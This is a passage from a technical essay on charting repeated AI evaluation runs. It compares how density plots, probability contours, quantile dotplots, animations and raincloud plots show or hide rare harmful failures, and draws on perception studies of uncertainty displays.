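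A non-linear colour scale can help an evaluator find failures during analysis. A published chart that uses one needs a labelled colour bar and a printed count of the failures.

### Lighting the surface from one side

In *Visualization-Driven Illumination for Density Plots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the linear colour scale and add shading to reveal isolated points. Their method calculates two density estimates, one with a wide bandwidth from Silverman's rule and one with a bandwidth of about one cell of the drawing grid. Subtracting one from the other leaves the fine detail, including a sharp feature at each isolated point. The software treats this detail as a landscape, exaggerates its slopes by a factor of five, and calculates how it would look with light from one side. It then applies the shading by changing the lightness of the plot's colours but not their hue or saturation,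 so readers can still look up densities on the colour bar.

The researchers compared this design with an ordinary density plot and two older shaded designs. Forty people recruited through Prolific each completed 240 trials with ten data sets of about 4,000 to 2.5 million points. The five artificial data sets had one outlier for every 1,000 points in the clusters, a rate much closer to the example's failure rate than the 20% to 40% in Correll and colleagues' experiment.

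In the outlier task, participants saw two small boxes, one empty and one containing a single point, and had to say which contained the point. The error rate was 83% with the ordinary density plot, 69% and 7% with the two older designs, and 6% with the new design. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, but rates could be higher because participants could also answer that they couldn't tell, which counted as an error. Many of the errors with the ordinary plot were probably answers of this kind, given because both boxes looked empty.

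The new design was also better for judging which of two regions was denser, with an error rate of 11% compared with 33% for the ordinary plot. When participants read a density from the colour bar, the average error was 5% of the maximum density with both designs, though they took about a second longer with the new one.

This is good evidence that an ordinary density plot hides single points and that shading can make them visible. But boxes marked where participants should look, so they didn't have to find outliers unaided, and they weren't asked to estimate how common outliers were. They wouldn't have been able to read that frequency from the colour bar, because an average reading error of 5% of the maximum is more than four times the height of a failure's bump in the example.

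## Probability contours

A contour plot reduces the density surface to a few lines. The most useful kind for repeated runs is the probability contour, which encloses the smallest area that holds a stated share of the estimated probability. In the example, the 95% contour is an oval around the ordinary runs, about 42 points wide in quality and 26 points high in harmfulness. All six failures lie outside it, so a chart with only this contour does not show that the system ever fails. A 99% contour may include a small ring around each failure or leave them all out, depending on the bandwidth and the software.

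### The smallest area that holds 95%

Statisticians call the area inside the line a highest density region. The standard reference is *Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions* (Hyndman, 1996). As Otto and Kahle (2023) restate the definition in *ggdensity*, the region for a share 1 − α is

*R* = {*x* : f(*x*) ≥ f_α},

where f_α is the largest density for which the region still holds at least 1 − α of the probability. For a 95% contour, α is 0.05. In practice f is a density estimate, so the contour depends on the bandwidth.

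The region is the smallest that can hold its share of the probability because its boundary has the same density all the way round, and every point outside has a lower density than every point inside. Replacing part of the region with an outside area of equal probability would therefore make it larger. For example, if a single score follows a standard normal distribution, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability and is 3.92 long. The interval from −2.33 to 1.75 also holds 95%, but it is 4.08 long.

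Hyndman, quoted on the blog of the software company SAS (2016), argues that these regions "are often the most appropriate subset to use to summarize a probability distribution." This makes them useful for showing typical behaviour, but they omit rare failures because their area is kept small by leaving out the sparsest outcomes first.

### Lines at equal steps of height

The lines on many contour plots don't enclose fixed shares of the probability. By default, ggplot2, a widely used charting package for R, draws lines at about ten round, evenly spaced density values. A reader who takes the outermost line for a 95% boundary can be badly wrong. When Otto and Kahle plotted 2,500 points from a bell-shaped distribution this way, nearly 20% of the estimated distribution fell outside that line.

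The error can be much larger when a system behaves in two ways. Suppose half the runs form a tight cluster, and the other half are centred elsewhere and spread four times as widely in both scores. The second group's peak is then a sixteenth as high as the first's. If the contour lines are drawn at every tenth of the higher peak's height, the whole second group is below the lowest line, and the plot omits more than half of the runs.

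The Python library seaborn draws true probability contours but numbers each one by the share of the probability outside it, so its default outermost line, 0.05, encloses 95%. Otto and Kahle's R package, also called ggdensity, draws lines at 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% by default. In the example, the chart shows failures with only one of these two defaults.

### Where the lines fall in the example

The ordinary runs form a nearly bell-shaped hill. At *r* standard deviations from the centre, the height of such a hill is exp(−*r*²/2) times the peak. With two scores, the share of the hill's probability beyond that distance is also exp(−*r*²/2), so a contour at 5% of the peak height leaves 5% of the probability outside it.

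The hill in the example holds only 99.4% of the probability, because the failures hold the rest. If the failures lie outside a 95% contour, its height *c*, as a share of the peak, must satisfy

0.994 × (1 − *c*) = 0.95,

which gives 4.4%. With bandwidths of 2.5 for quality and 1.6 for harmfulness, each failure's bump is 1.1% as high as the peak, so all six are well below the line.

For a 99% contour, the same equation would put the line at 0.40%. The failures' bumps are higher than that, so the tops of the bumps must be inside the contour and the equation has to count them. Each bump is a small bell-shaped hill, and a line at height *c* leaves out a share *c*/0.011 of it:

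0.994 × (1 − *c*) + 0.006 × (1 − *c*/0.011) = 0.99.

The solution is 0.65%, and each failure gets a ring about 5 points wide and 3 points high. Doubling both bandwidths lowers the density at the failures to 0.35% of the peak. This density is entirely below the contour level, so the first equation applies again and the rings disappear.

| Contour | Bandwidths | Height of the line | Height of each failure | Failures visible |
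|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 and 1.6 | 4.4% | 1.1% | none |
| 99% | 2.5 and 1.6 | 0.65% | 1.1% | six rings |
| 99% | 5.0 and 3.2 | 0.40% | 0.35% | none |

The same 1,000 runs thus appear with or without failures, depending on the bandwidths. The rings are already gone at about 1.8 times the original values. The seaborn documentation advises users to try more and less smoothing. An evaluator who did this would see six failures appear and disappear, and nothing in the plot would show which version to trust.

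### Two ways to place the line

Two programs can also draw different contours from the same density estimate. ggdensity places the contour by numerical integration. It calculates the density on a grid of 100 by 100 points and divides each value by the total, so they sum to 1. It then adds the values from highest to lowest until they reach the chosen share, and draws the contour at the density of the last point added.

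Hyndman's R package hdrcde, whose current manual is *Highest Density Regions and Conditional Density Estimation* (2026), uses what he calls the density quantile approach. It calculates the density at each observed run and places the contour so that the chosen share of runs has a higher density. A fixed share of runs therefore always falls outside the contour, however large the sample.

Otto and Kahle report that the density quantile and numerical integration approaches perform similarly in practice, but the two can give completely different results for isolated failures. Each run adds its own bump to the density estimate, so the estimated density at a run is never below 1.1% of the peak. The six failures are almost exactly at this minimum because each is far from every other run. With the density quantile approach, the 99% contour leaves out the ten runs with the lowest density, which are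 the six failures and four outlying ordinary runs, so the failures get no rings. Numerical integration puts the 99% contour at 0.65% of the peak, below the minimum, so all 1,000 runs are inside it.

### Scattered failures and clustered failures

Whichever approach the software uses, failures with a total estimated probability of *p* can all lie outside a contour that encloses 1 − *p* or less. In the example, this applies to any contour up to 99.4%. A 95% contour can leave out failures that occur in almost 5% of runs, more than eight times the observed rate. A contour that encloses more than 1 − *p* must include some of the failures' probability, but an evaluator has to know how rare the failures are to choose one.

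Whether a contour leaves out the failures depends on their density. If all six failures had nearly identical scores, their bumps would add up to one about 6.6% as high as the main peak. The 95% contour would lie at about 4.6% of the peak's height, so it would draw a separate ring around the failures. If a second system had 36 failures spread evenly across the top of the chart, each would have a bump about 1.1% as high as the main peak. The 95% contour would lie at about 1.5%, so none of these failures would get a ring. Only the first system would appear to fail, even though the second fails six times as often.

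A contour chart will show a visible island if a system occasionally gives the same harmful answer, but not if it fails in many different ways, which may be harder to fix.

### What a ring round one run suggests

The kernel sets the width of a ring around a single run, as it does for the coloured patches on a logarithmic scale, so the ring is not evidence that the next failure will land inside it. The six rings in the example make up about 5% of the enclosed area but hold only 0.25% of the estimated probability. The "99%" label is also easy to misread, because it refers to the main region and all the rings together.

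A ring doesn't necessarily mark a failure either. When the contour level is this low, any run far enough from its neighbours gets a ring, so a few harmless runs at the edge of the main cloud would probably have rings or bulges too. Drawing the harm threshold as a horizontal line at 80 at least shows which rings are on the harmful side.

Without rings, readers may think the outermost line marks the limit of what the system can do, much as some people think the edge of a hurricane forecast cone marks the limit of the danger.

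### How precisely the data fix an outer contour

A contour is an estimate, and another 1,000 runs would put it somewhere else. *Density Level Sets* (Chen, Genovese and Wasserman, 2015) shows that the error in a contour's position is approximately the error in the estimated density at that point divided by the density's slope there. Where the slope is steep, a small error in the density barely moves the contour. Far from the peak, the density is nearly flat and estimated from few runs, so the contour's position is less certain.

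For the bell-shaped hill in the example, their formula gives the position of the contour's left or right edge a standard error of about 0.7 quality points at 50%, 1.2 at 95% and 2.4 at 99%. These figures ignore the error in the height chosen for the contour. The 99% figure is only a rough guide, since the formula works best with many runs near the contour.

The height of the line is also uncertain. Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, distinguish a contour at a fixed height from one that encloses a fixed share of the probability, whose height must be estimated from the data. Six failures can therefore change the contour around the ordinary runs. Without them, the 99% line would lie at 1.0% of the peak instead of 0.65%, and the main oval would be about 1.2 quality points narrower on each side.

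Chen and colleagues' theory requires the surface to have a slope everywhere along the contour. The surface is flat at the top of a bump, so this condition fails exactly where a ring is about to appear or vanish. They also estimate contours of the smoothed density instead of the original one, because the small details that smoothing removes, such as a ring round one run, are the hardest to estimate.

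Their method for showing the uncertainty resamples the data repeatedly, recalculates the contour each time and measures the largest distance between the old and new lines. It then widens the line into a band that covers most of these shifts. When failures are isolated, the band becomes too wide to be useful. A redrawn sample of 1,000 runs omits any particular run about 37% of the time, so only about 6% of samples include all six failures. When one is missing, the distance from its ring to the nearest remaining line is typically 10 points or more.

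Another method marks every place where the density could plausibly reach the chosen height. *Nonparametric Confidence Regions for Level Sets* (2019) found that such methods slightly outperformed distance-based ones in theory and simulations. They still can't make a single run informative about where other failures would fall.

Choosing the bandwidth specifically for the contour may help with the main region. Samworth and Wand (2010), in *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation*, took samples of 1,000 from a distribution with a narrow spike on top of a broad hill. The best bandwidth for a 20% region was considerably larger than the best one for the whole density. Doss and Weng extended the approach to two or more scores, choosing the bandwidth that minimises the probability in the areas where the estimated and true regions differ. Missing six failures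 in 1,000 would add at most 0.6 percentage points to this error, so a nearly optimal bandwidth can still hide all six.

### A contour of outcomes is not a confidence region

Evaluators sometimes draw a different oval on the same axes, a 95% confidence region for the mean. It shows how precisely they know the average quality and harmfulness, whereas the 95% probability contour shows where individual runs fall. In the example, the confidence region is about 1.3 points wide and 1.2 points high, while the contour is 42 by 26. With 100,000 runs, the confidence region would shrink to a tenth of its size in each direction, but the contour would still be about 40 points wide.

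A reader who mistook the small oval for the range of outcomes would be making the same mistake that readers made with error bars in the boulder experiment. Mistaking the large oval for the uncertainty in the average would make the average seem much less precise than it is. Neither oval contains the failures, so labelling the ovals correctly doesn't make the failures visible.

### Comparing systems

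Contours work best for comparing the usual behaviour of several systems. One 50% line and one 95% line per system show where its scores centre, how much they vary and whether higher quality tends to come with higher harmfulness. Three systems need six lines instead of 3,000 overlapping dots. Contours also keep systems with different numbers of runs comparable, because extra runs don't make a contour look heavier as they do with transparent dots.

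Otto and Kahle use contours in this way to compare the bills and flippers of three penguin species. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to each species instead of using a kernel density estimate, so the contours are smooth ellipses. These make the groups easy to compare, especially in small samples, where a kernel estimate can be lumpy. But a fitted ellipse can't split into separate regions. In the example, the six failures would increase the height of the 95% ellipse from about 24 to 38 points, and a reader would see only a somewhat more variable system.

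Even when rings appear, they are a poor basis for comparing systems. The system described earlier with the same six failures but twice the variation in its ordinary runs would get 99% rings with almost three times the area, using the same bandwidths.

### What the caption must state

The caption should give the share that the contour encloses, the bandwidths, and the number of runs and failures outside. Readers can't work out these counts from the share alone. A 95% contour from the density quantile approach leaves 50 of the 1,000 runs outside, but one from numerical integration would leave out only about 35, because smoothing makes the estimated distribution wider than the data. If the contour has separate rings, the caption should count the runs outside the main region, since every run may fall inside one of the rings.

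For a 95% contour from the density quantile approach, the description could read: "The line encloses the 95% of runs with the highest estimated density (kernel density estimate, bandwidths 2.5 for quality and 1.6 for harmfulness). Of 1,000 runs, 50 lie outside, including all 6 failures." An evaluator can also plot the runs outside the line as individual points, as Hyndman's software does in one of its scatterplots, but 44 of the 50 points would be harmless runs.

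## How displays change the failure rate that readers perceive

A reader can notice every failure on a chart and still misjudge how often the system fails. The shading experiment on density plots tested only whether people could notice a point, by asking them which of two boxes contained one. To judge a failure rate, a reader needs the number of failures and the number of runs, and a display can distort either number.

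If 6 of 1,000 runs fail, the observed failure rate is 0.6%. A reader who mistakes the blob of points in a crowded scatterplot for about a hundred runs perceives a rate of about 6%. Another reader, who knows that a density plot contains 1,000 runs but sees no failures in it, perceives a rate of zero. The first reader is off by 5.4 percentage points and the second by only 0.6, but the second won't prepare for failures at all. For rare failures, the ratio between the perceived and observed rates matters more than the difference in points. Most of the experiments below measured differences in points, which makes sense for the moderate probabilities they used.

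### One hurricane forecast, two displays

Some of the best evidence that individual marks can sway readers comes from weather maps. Forecasters produce many possible tracks for a hurricane, and can either draw the tracks or summarise the forecast as a cone, which marks the area that the storm's centre has a 66% chance of hitting. The cone widens with time because forecasts further ahead are less certain. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested how people read the two displays in three experiments with students at the University of Utah.

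The first experiment analysed answers from 179 students. Each saw either cones or sets of tracks, with a red dot marking an oil rig. They had to assume that the hurricane would hit the rig, then choose its diameter or wind speed there from a nine-step scale. Neither display showed size or strength, so the correct answer was always "no change". For rigs near the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone gave sizes 0.69 steps larger and wind speeds 0.85 steps higher than those who saw tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the track group. Only 39% of the cone group and 53% of the track group agreed with the correct reading, that forecasters were less certain about later positions.

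The tracks caused a different mistake. In the second experiment, 43 students saw only tracks, with two oil rigs about 100 km apart, and chose the rig that would suffer more damage. The tracks were densest near the middle of the forecast, so the rig closer to the middle was always the better answer. One rig always lay exactly on a track. When it was the closer rig, the researchers' statistical model gave a 99.7% probability that a typical student would choose correctly. When it was the farther rig, that probability fell to 64.2%.

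A third experiment repeated the test with 35 students and added the answer "equal damage", which they gave in about a fifth of trials. Among the remaining answers, the predicted choice of the closer rig fell from almost 100% to 54.6%. The effect was even larger in the raw counts. Students chose the farther rig in more than half of trials (238 of 420) when a track passed through it, but in only 1 of 481 when the track passed through the closer rig.

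### What carries over to dots and contours

Like a track, a failure in a scatterplot of AI runs is one possible outcome among many, and its exact position is largely a matter of chance. In the example, one failure has a quality score of 62 and none is near 69. If asked which score the next failure was more likely to have, many readers would probably say 62, although six scattered failures are hardly any evidence for that. Readers might also assume that the gap between the failures at 34 and 48 is safe. An engineer who designed safeguards around the six observed positions would be making this mistake.

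The experiment is much weaker evidence about the overall failure rate, because the students judged damage at particular places, not the probability of a hit. Padilla and colleagues suspect that single tracks matter less when people judge an area or a general pattern, and they cite research in which outliers did not affect judgements of a trend. A failure rate describes the whole set of runs, so single failures may also have less effect on how readers judge it. The displays differ too, since a track passes through many places and a dot covers only one. The results are a reason to test whether visible failures inflate the perceived rate, but they don't show that this happens.

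People misread the cone partly because it is drawn on a map, where a wider shape can easily look like a larger object. Padilla and colleagues expect summary displays to work best when nobody can mistake their boundaries for physical ones. A 95% contour on a chart of quality against harmfulness has no physical size, so the belief that something is growing doesn't carry over directly.

A chart of average harmfulness over the course of training is more like the hurricane cone. If the evaluator did fewer runs at the later stages, a band of confidence intervals around the average would widen, and some readers might conclude that the system was becoming more harmful. Readers could similarly take a larger oval on an ordinary contour plot as a sign of more failures, when it shows only that typical runs vary more. Both mistakes are plausible, but the hurricane experiments didn't test for either.

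### Quantile dotplots

If individual marks attract so much attention, a designer could choose them so that counting them gives the right probability. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) applied this idea in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, where they developed the quantile dotplot to show bus arrival times on a phone. The plot has a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability, so in a plot with 20 dots each represents 5%.

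Drawing random outcomes would be simpler, but a small random set can look very different each time. The software therefore takes evenly spaced quantiles. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the distribution lies. With *n* dots, the usual position of dot *i* is

*x*ᵢ = Q((*i* − 0.5)/*n*),

where Q(*p*) is the score that a share *p* of the runs falls below. Each dot then sits at the middle of its share of the probability. Dots with similar scores form a stack, so the plot has roughly the shape of a density curve, but readers can count instead of comparing areas. Kay and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is willing to miss the bus 3 times in 50. On a plot with 50 dots, the passenger counts three from the left and arrives by the time that they mark.

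Their experiment had 541 participants, 90% of whom already used an app for live bus times. Each person answered two probability questions in each of four scenarios, with a different display each time: a density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots, or 50 thin stripes. One scenario asked for the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes, leaving no time to buy coffee. People answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

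The estimates were slightly too high on average, by similar amounts for all four displays, but their consistency varied between displays. For a true probability of 50%, estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with the 20-dot plot and about 1.15 times that with the density curve. Estimates from 100 dots varied about as much as those from the density curve, perhaps because people weren't willing to count so many dots and judged the area instead. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and their confidence was weakly related to their accuracy for that display but not for the others.

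A modest advantage of one or two points in consistency may still improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with incentives in which people decided when to catch a bus. People made better decisions with quantile dotplots.

### Animated draws

An animation can also make a probability countable, because each frame shows one possible outcome and viewers can see how often something happens. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that when a plot showed two or three quantities, people judged things such as how reliably one exceeds another much more accurately from animations than from error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, accuracy was similar across the three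 formats. Whether harmfulness exceeds a fixed threshold is a question about a single quantity, so these results give little reason to expect animation to help with failure rates, even when failures are common.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared both formats with density curves and 95% intervals. The analysis included 622 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, each of whom used one type of display. In a task resembling a fantasy sports game, they saw charts of the points a team might score with and without a new player, and estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player. The true answers ranged from 55 to 95. Half of each person's charts also had a line at each mean, which made little difference to the estimates.

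| Display, without the lines for the means | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot, 20 dots | 8.6 |
| Density curve | 12.4 |
| Animated draws | 14.0 |
| 95% interval | 14.8 |

People underestimated the effect of the new player with every display. Kale and colleagues also asked people how they had used the charts, and 442 gave informative answers. About 62% of them compared the distance between the two distributions without mentioning their widths. In the animation group, the best method was to count the frames in which the team did better with the player, but only 19 of 121 people reported doing anything similar.

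### Why these errors don't predict errors below 1%

An average error of 8.6 points is about 14 times the example's failure rate of 0.6%. A reader's error at that rate would probably be smaller, because errors tend to shrink near the ends of the scale. It is hard to say how much smaller, because two reasonable ways of extending Kay and colleagues' result give very different answers.

One way is to assume that people misjudge the odds (the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure) by the same factor at every probability. At a true probability of 50%, an estimate one standard deviation too high is 61%, and its odds are 1.56 times the true odds. Applying the same factor to the example gives a range of about 0.4% to 0.9%, which would be accurate enough for most purposes.

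The other extrapolation uses the beta distribution that Kay and colleagues fitted to their participants' answers. If the parameter that controls the spread stays the same, the standard deviation is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it falls from 11 percentage points at 50% to 1.7 at 0.6%. A standard deviation of 1.7 points is almost three times the failure rate, so readers' answers would be of little use. The experiment can't show which extrapolation is more accurate, because its slider had 100 steps and someone who believed the probability was 0.6% could only have chosen 0 or 1.

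The ranking of displays might also change when failure rates are below 1%. Twenty dots beat a density curve at moderate probabilities because people could count several dots on each side of a boundary, but at these lower rates there may be no dots on the failure side to count.

### The example in a quantile dotplot

With harmfulness scores from the 1,000 runs, the number of failures in the plot depends on the number of dots:

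| Dots | Runs that each dot represents | Failures shown | Failure rate from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | 0.6% |

On the plot with 50 dots, the highest dot is at the 99th percentile, a harmfulness score of about 28. A reader who counted the dots correctly would conclude that the system never fails. With 100 dots, the highest is at the 99.5th percentile, which falls among the six failures, so the same reader would count a failure rate of 1%. Some software might instead place dot *i* at Q(*i*/(*n* + 1)). The highest of 100 dots would then be at about the 99th percentile, and the plot would again show no failures.

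The same rounding distorts comparisons between systems. On a 100-dot plot, five failures in 1,000 runs produce no dot above the threshold, while 6 to 15 failures produce exactly one. A system with a failure rate of 0.6% would therefore look the same as one with a rate of 1.5%, but different from one with a rate of 0.5%.

The single dot also understates the severity of the six failures it represents, because it is at 82, the score of the mildest one, while the six average 90. The dotplot leaves out quality scores as well, because quantiles require the runs to be in a single order, and runs with two scores have no natural order. A second dotplot for quality wouldn't show which dots were failures.

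Using more dots solves the rounding problem, and the drawback that Kay and colleagues found with 100 dots may not apply here. They note that dots in the tail of a distribution are often still easy to count when the middle is too crowded, and rare failures are in the tail. Hullman points out in a blog post, *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, that people can recognise up to about four objects at a glance without counting. Three failures among 500 dots would be easy to see, but readers would also have to know the total. One commenter on the post had forgotten that the plot contained 20 dots and had already decided not to bother counting them.

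The same post explains that a dot plot doesn't show whether a gap between dots is empty or only thinly populated. In the tail of a smooth distribution, values in a gap are still possible, because each dot stands for probability that extends some way on either side, so an experienced reader mentally spreads the outer dots out. But in the example's 100-dot plot, the second-highest dot is at about 27, the highest is at 82, and no run scored between them. Spreading those two dots out would suggest moderately harmful runs that the system never produced.

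### The example as an animation

Kale and colleagues' animation showed 20 frames at 2.5 frames a second and repeated every 8 seconds. The frames used the same 20 quantiles as the dotplot, so an animation of the example made this way would never show a failure.

Suppose instead that each frame shows a run chosen at random from the 1,000. It takes about 498 frames, or 3 minutes and 19 seconds at the same speed, for a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Shuffling the runs so that none repeats reduces this to a little under 400 frames. To see all six failures and be sure of the observed rate, a viewer would have to watch all 1,000 frames, for 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and count failures that each stay on screen for 0.4 seconds.

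Most people would stop watching much earlier, and the failure rate they perceived would then depend on chance. Twenty random frames have the same limits as a batch of 20 runs, so most viewers would see no failures and the rest would see a rate of at least 5%. After 115 frames, or 46 seconds, half of viewers would still have seen no failures.

When people learn about a rare event from a small number of experiences, such as a tester who tries a chatbot 50 times, most will have no direct evidence that the event ever happens and will probably give it too little weight. Sampling alone produces this effect, even if they reason correctly. But it doesn't determine how the few who see the event will react, and someone who has just watched a system do something dangerous may well give that one case far too much weight.

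The main reason for using an animation is that the frequency of failure frames matches the failure rate. An evaluator loses that match by showing failures more often than they occur, or by slowing the animation down for them, so that every viewer sees at least one.

### An accurate estimate may not lead to a better decision

Readers of an AI evaluation usually want the failure rate to help them make a decision. Kale and colleagues' participants also had to make a decision, and the display that produced the most accurate estimates didn't produce the best decisions. Participants could pay $1 million of game money for the new player to improve their chance of a $3.17 million prize. Someone maximising expected winnings would buy the player only if the team scored more with the player at least 74% of the time.

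Density curves without mean lines led to the least biased decisions overall. When the distributions were narrow, people using quantile dotplots without mean lines bought the player slightly too often, and adding the lines removed this bias. When the distributions were wide, people bought too often with every display. Many people who estimated the probabilities badly still made good decisions. The researchers suggest that people may use different shortcuts for estimating probabilities and for making decisions, though they offered a bonus only for the decisions.

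In *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) gave the judgment task and the decision task to different people. Everyone saw the same five options, four of which had a cost, a possible profit and a probability of success between 25% and 90%. The fifth was to do nothing. One group said which option was best, and the other said which they would choose. The displays were quantile dotplots, density plots and bars whose length showed the probability. Some questions were about buying players for a sports team and others about getting aid to orphans in a war.

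The first experiment, with 300 people, was inconclusive, perhaps because the task was so easy that many answers were perfect. In a harder version with 301 people, choices were somewhat closer to the best expected outcome than judgements were. The evidence was clearest for the probability bars and the war scenario. People in the judgement group were also more likely to pick the option of doing nothing. Oral and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because they made many comparisons without correcting for their number and because an earlier experiment about choosing a house found the opposite. They conclude that researchers can't safely substitute judgements for decisions.

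A chart could therefore help readers perceive an AI system's failure rate accurately without improving their decisions about releasing it, so perception and decisions need separate tests. The experiments can't show which way a release decision would go wrong, partly because "doing nothing" could mean holding back a new system or leaving a faulty one in service.

### Small probabilities and the harmless cases

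Medical researchers often explain small risks with an icon array, a grid with one symbol for each patient and a different colour for those who come to harm. The grid of prompts by runs is a display of this kind. For the example, an icon array would have 1,000 symbols, six of them dark, so readers could see both the number of failures and the total.

The evidence on whether icon arrays help people judge risk is mixed. A review that Kay and colleagues cite found that the arrays made people's assessments of health risks more accurate. Oral and colleagues describe other experiments in which people who saw icons instead of numbers offered more money for a product that reduced a risk. The researchers attributed this to icons drawing attention to the people at risk and distorting how large the risk seems. But willingness to pay doesn't directly measure perceived probability. People might pay more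 because they overestimate the risk, or because they understand it correctly and icons make them care about it more than numbers do.

If displays change the perceived risk by drawing attention to the people at risk, showing the harmless cases should matter a great deal. A row of six dark symbols without the other 994 shows only the numerator, so readers have to imagine the denominator. A full array shows both, although readers may still look mainly at the dark symbols. A scatterplot with merged dots is somewhere between the two, because merging shrinks the ordinary runs' share of the ink.

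Stating frequencies as whole numbers can help even without a picture. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which gynaecologists learned that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms detect 90% of cancers, and that 9% of women without cancer also test positive. When asked about a patient's chance of having cancer, 79% of the doctors answered incorrectly. After they learned to convert the percentages into counts of people, 87% answered correctly.

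Expressed as counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 women without it. Only 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive therefore have cancer. An imperfect judge of rare failures creates the same problem, and "15 runs flagged, 5 confirmed" should be easier to understand than a detection rate and a false-positive rate. But the doctors had received training and the correct answer was about 9%, so the result may not apply to untrained readers or to rates below 1%. The study supports giving counts in captions more than it supports any type of chart.

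None of these studies used data from AI evaluations, and none compared a scatterplot, a density plot and a contour plot of the same runs. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to communicate the uncertainty of machine-learning predictions and concludes that the best choice depends on the task. It covers how confident a system is in a prediction, not how often repeated runs fail. An experiment on perceived failure rates would also need a finer answer scale than these studies used. Asking "How many of the next 10,000 runs would fail?" would let readers answer 6, 60 or 600. On a scale from 0 to 100, they would mostly round those answers to 0, 1 and 6.

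## Displays that keep both typical runs and rare failures visible

A scatterplot shows every failure, but where points overlap, readers can't tell how many ordinary runs there are. Density plots and contours show the ordinary runs well but hide the failures. Several designs combine the two approaches by drawing common runs as a shape and rare ones as separate marks. These designs differ in how they classify runs as rare and in whether readers can still tell how rare those runs are.

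### Splatterplots

*Splatterplots* (Mayorga and Gleicher, 2013) presents a chart for data sets too large for an ordinary scatterplot. It draws a smooth contour around each dense region and plots points in sparse regions individually. It also limits how much data it shows in any one area of the screen, so the chart doesn't fill up as the data set grows. Each group in the data has its own contours, and their colours blend where they overlap. *PixelatedScatter* criticises this kind of blending because the mixed colours make the groups harder to tell apart, which would matter when comparing several AI systems.

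In the example, most of the separate dots around a 95% contour would be harmless runs with unusual scores. But if all six failures had nearly identical scores, the software would replace them with a small patch, and nobody could count them.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the harm threshold to choose which runs get separate marks. *Generating colorblind-friendly scatter plots for single-cell data* presents scatterHatch, an R package for biologists that allows this. By default, the package automatically separates dense clusters from sparse points, then draws a coarse pattern such as stripes over the clusters and marks the sparse points individually. Users can also supply their own list of sparse points, so an evaluator could supply the failures.

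*Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (Quadri, Nieves and colleagues, 2022) describes a later design, the Sunspot Plot, which blends gradually from a continuous surface in dense areas to separate points in sparse ones. This avoids an abrupt boundary, but readers may not be able to tell where a mark starts to represent a single run.

### Raincloud plots

A raincloud plot shows one score at a time, with several views of it side by side. In *Teru Teru Bōzu*, Correll (2023) divides the plot into three parts. The "cloud" summarises the shape of the distribution, usually with a density curve. The "rain" plots every value individually. Optional "lightning" adds summary statistics, such as a mean with an interval. Of the first 50 relevant examples Correll collected from an image search, 48 used a density curve as the cloud, 40 used randomly jittered dots as the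 rain, and 38 included a box plot.

Correll considers this standard combination poor. He thinks a chart should change noticeably when the data change in an important way, and otherwise stay much the same. Random jitter breaks this rule because the software moves the dots each time it draws the chart, so two drawings of the same data look different. He demonstrates this with sets of ten charts, exactly two of which contain identical data. The matching pair is hard to find among the jittered dots but easy to find from density curves.

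Box plots have the opposite fault, since very different data can produce the same box. Their whiskers are also ambiguous, because some cover the full range of the data and others extend at most 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the box. For the example's harmfulness scores, full-range whiskers would reach 98 whether the run that scored 98 was the only failure or one of several. The shorter whiskers would stop at about 28, and the plot would mark roughly 13 runs as outliers, though about seven of them were harmless.

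For the rain, Correll recommends either spreading the dots in a more orderly way or using a strip plot, which draws a thin line at each value. The lines merge where values are common, but he accepts this because the density curve already shows where values concentrate. He calls the principle mutual defence, meaning that each part of the chart should make up for a weakness in another.

The principle works well for the example. Above a score of 80, the density curve is only about two pixels high, but the strip plot shows six separate lines. Below about 30, the strip is a solid dark band, but the curve shows how the scores are distributed. Neither part shows the failure rate, because readers can't count the lines in the band. The plot also leaves out quality, but an evaluator could draw a second raincloud for quality and colour the same six runs in both.

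Correll warns against using a quantile dotplot as the upper part (the "cloud") of a raincloud plot, because each of its dots would represent many runs, while the similar dots below (the "rain") each represent one.

He supports his argument with simulations and visual examples but does not test it on readers. He notes that little research exists on how people combine the parts of such a chart, and that the individual values might distract someone who only needs to compare averages.

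### Very large samples

An evaluator with hundreds of thousands of runs, perhaps from the logs of a deployed system, may have thousands of failures, and separate marks for them will overlap. *PixelatedScatter* handles data on this scale by using single pixels as marks. The software first divides the chart into regions of roughly even density, then decides how many pixels to fill in each. Filling pixels in proportion to the number of points would leave sparse regions almost blank, so it stretches the differences between sparse regions. This keeps the regions in the correct order of density but changes the ratios between them. Finally, it divides each region's pixels among the classes of point, such as failures and ordinary runs, and places them close to the original data.

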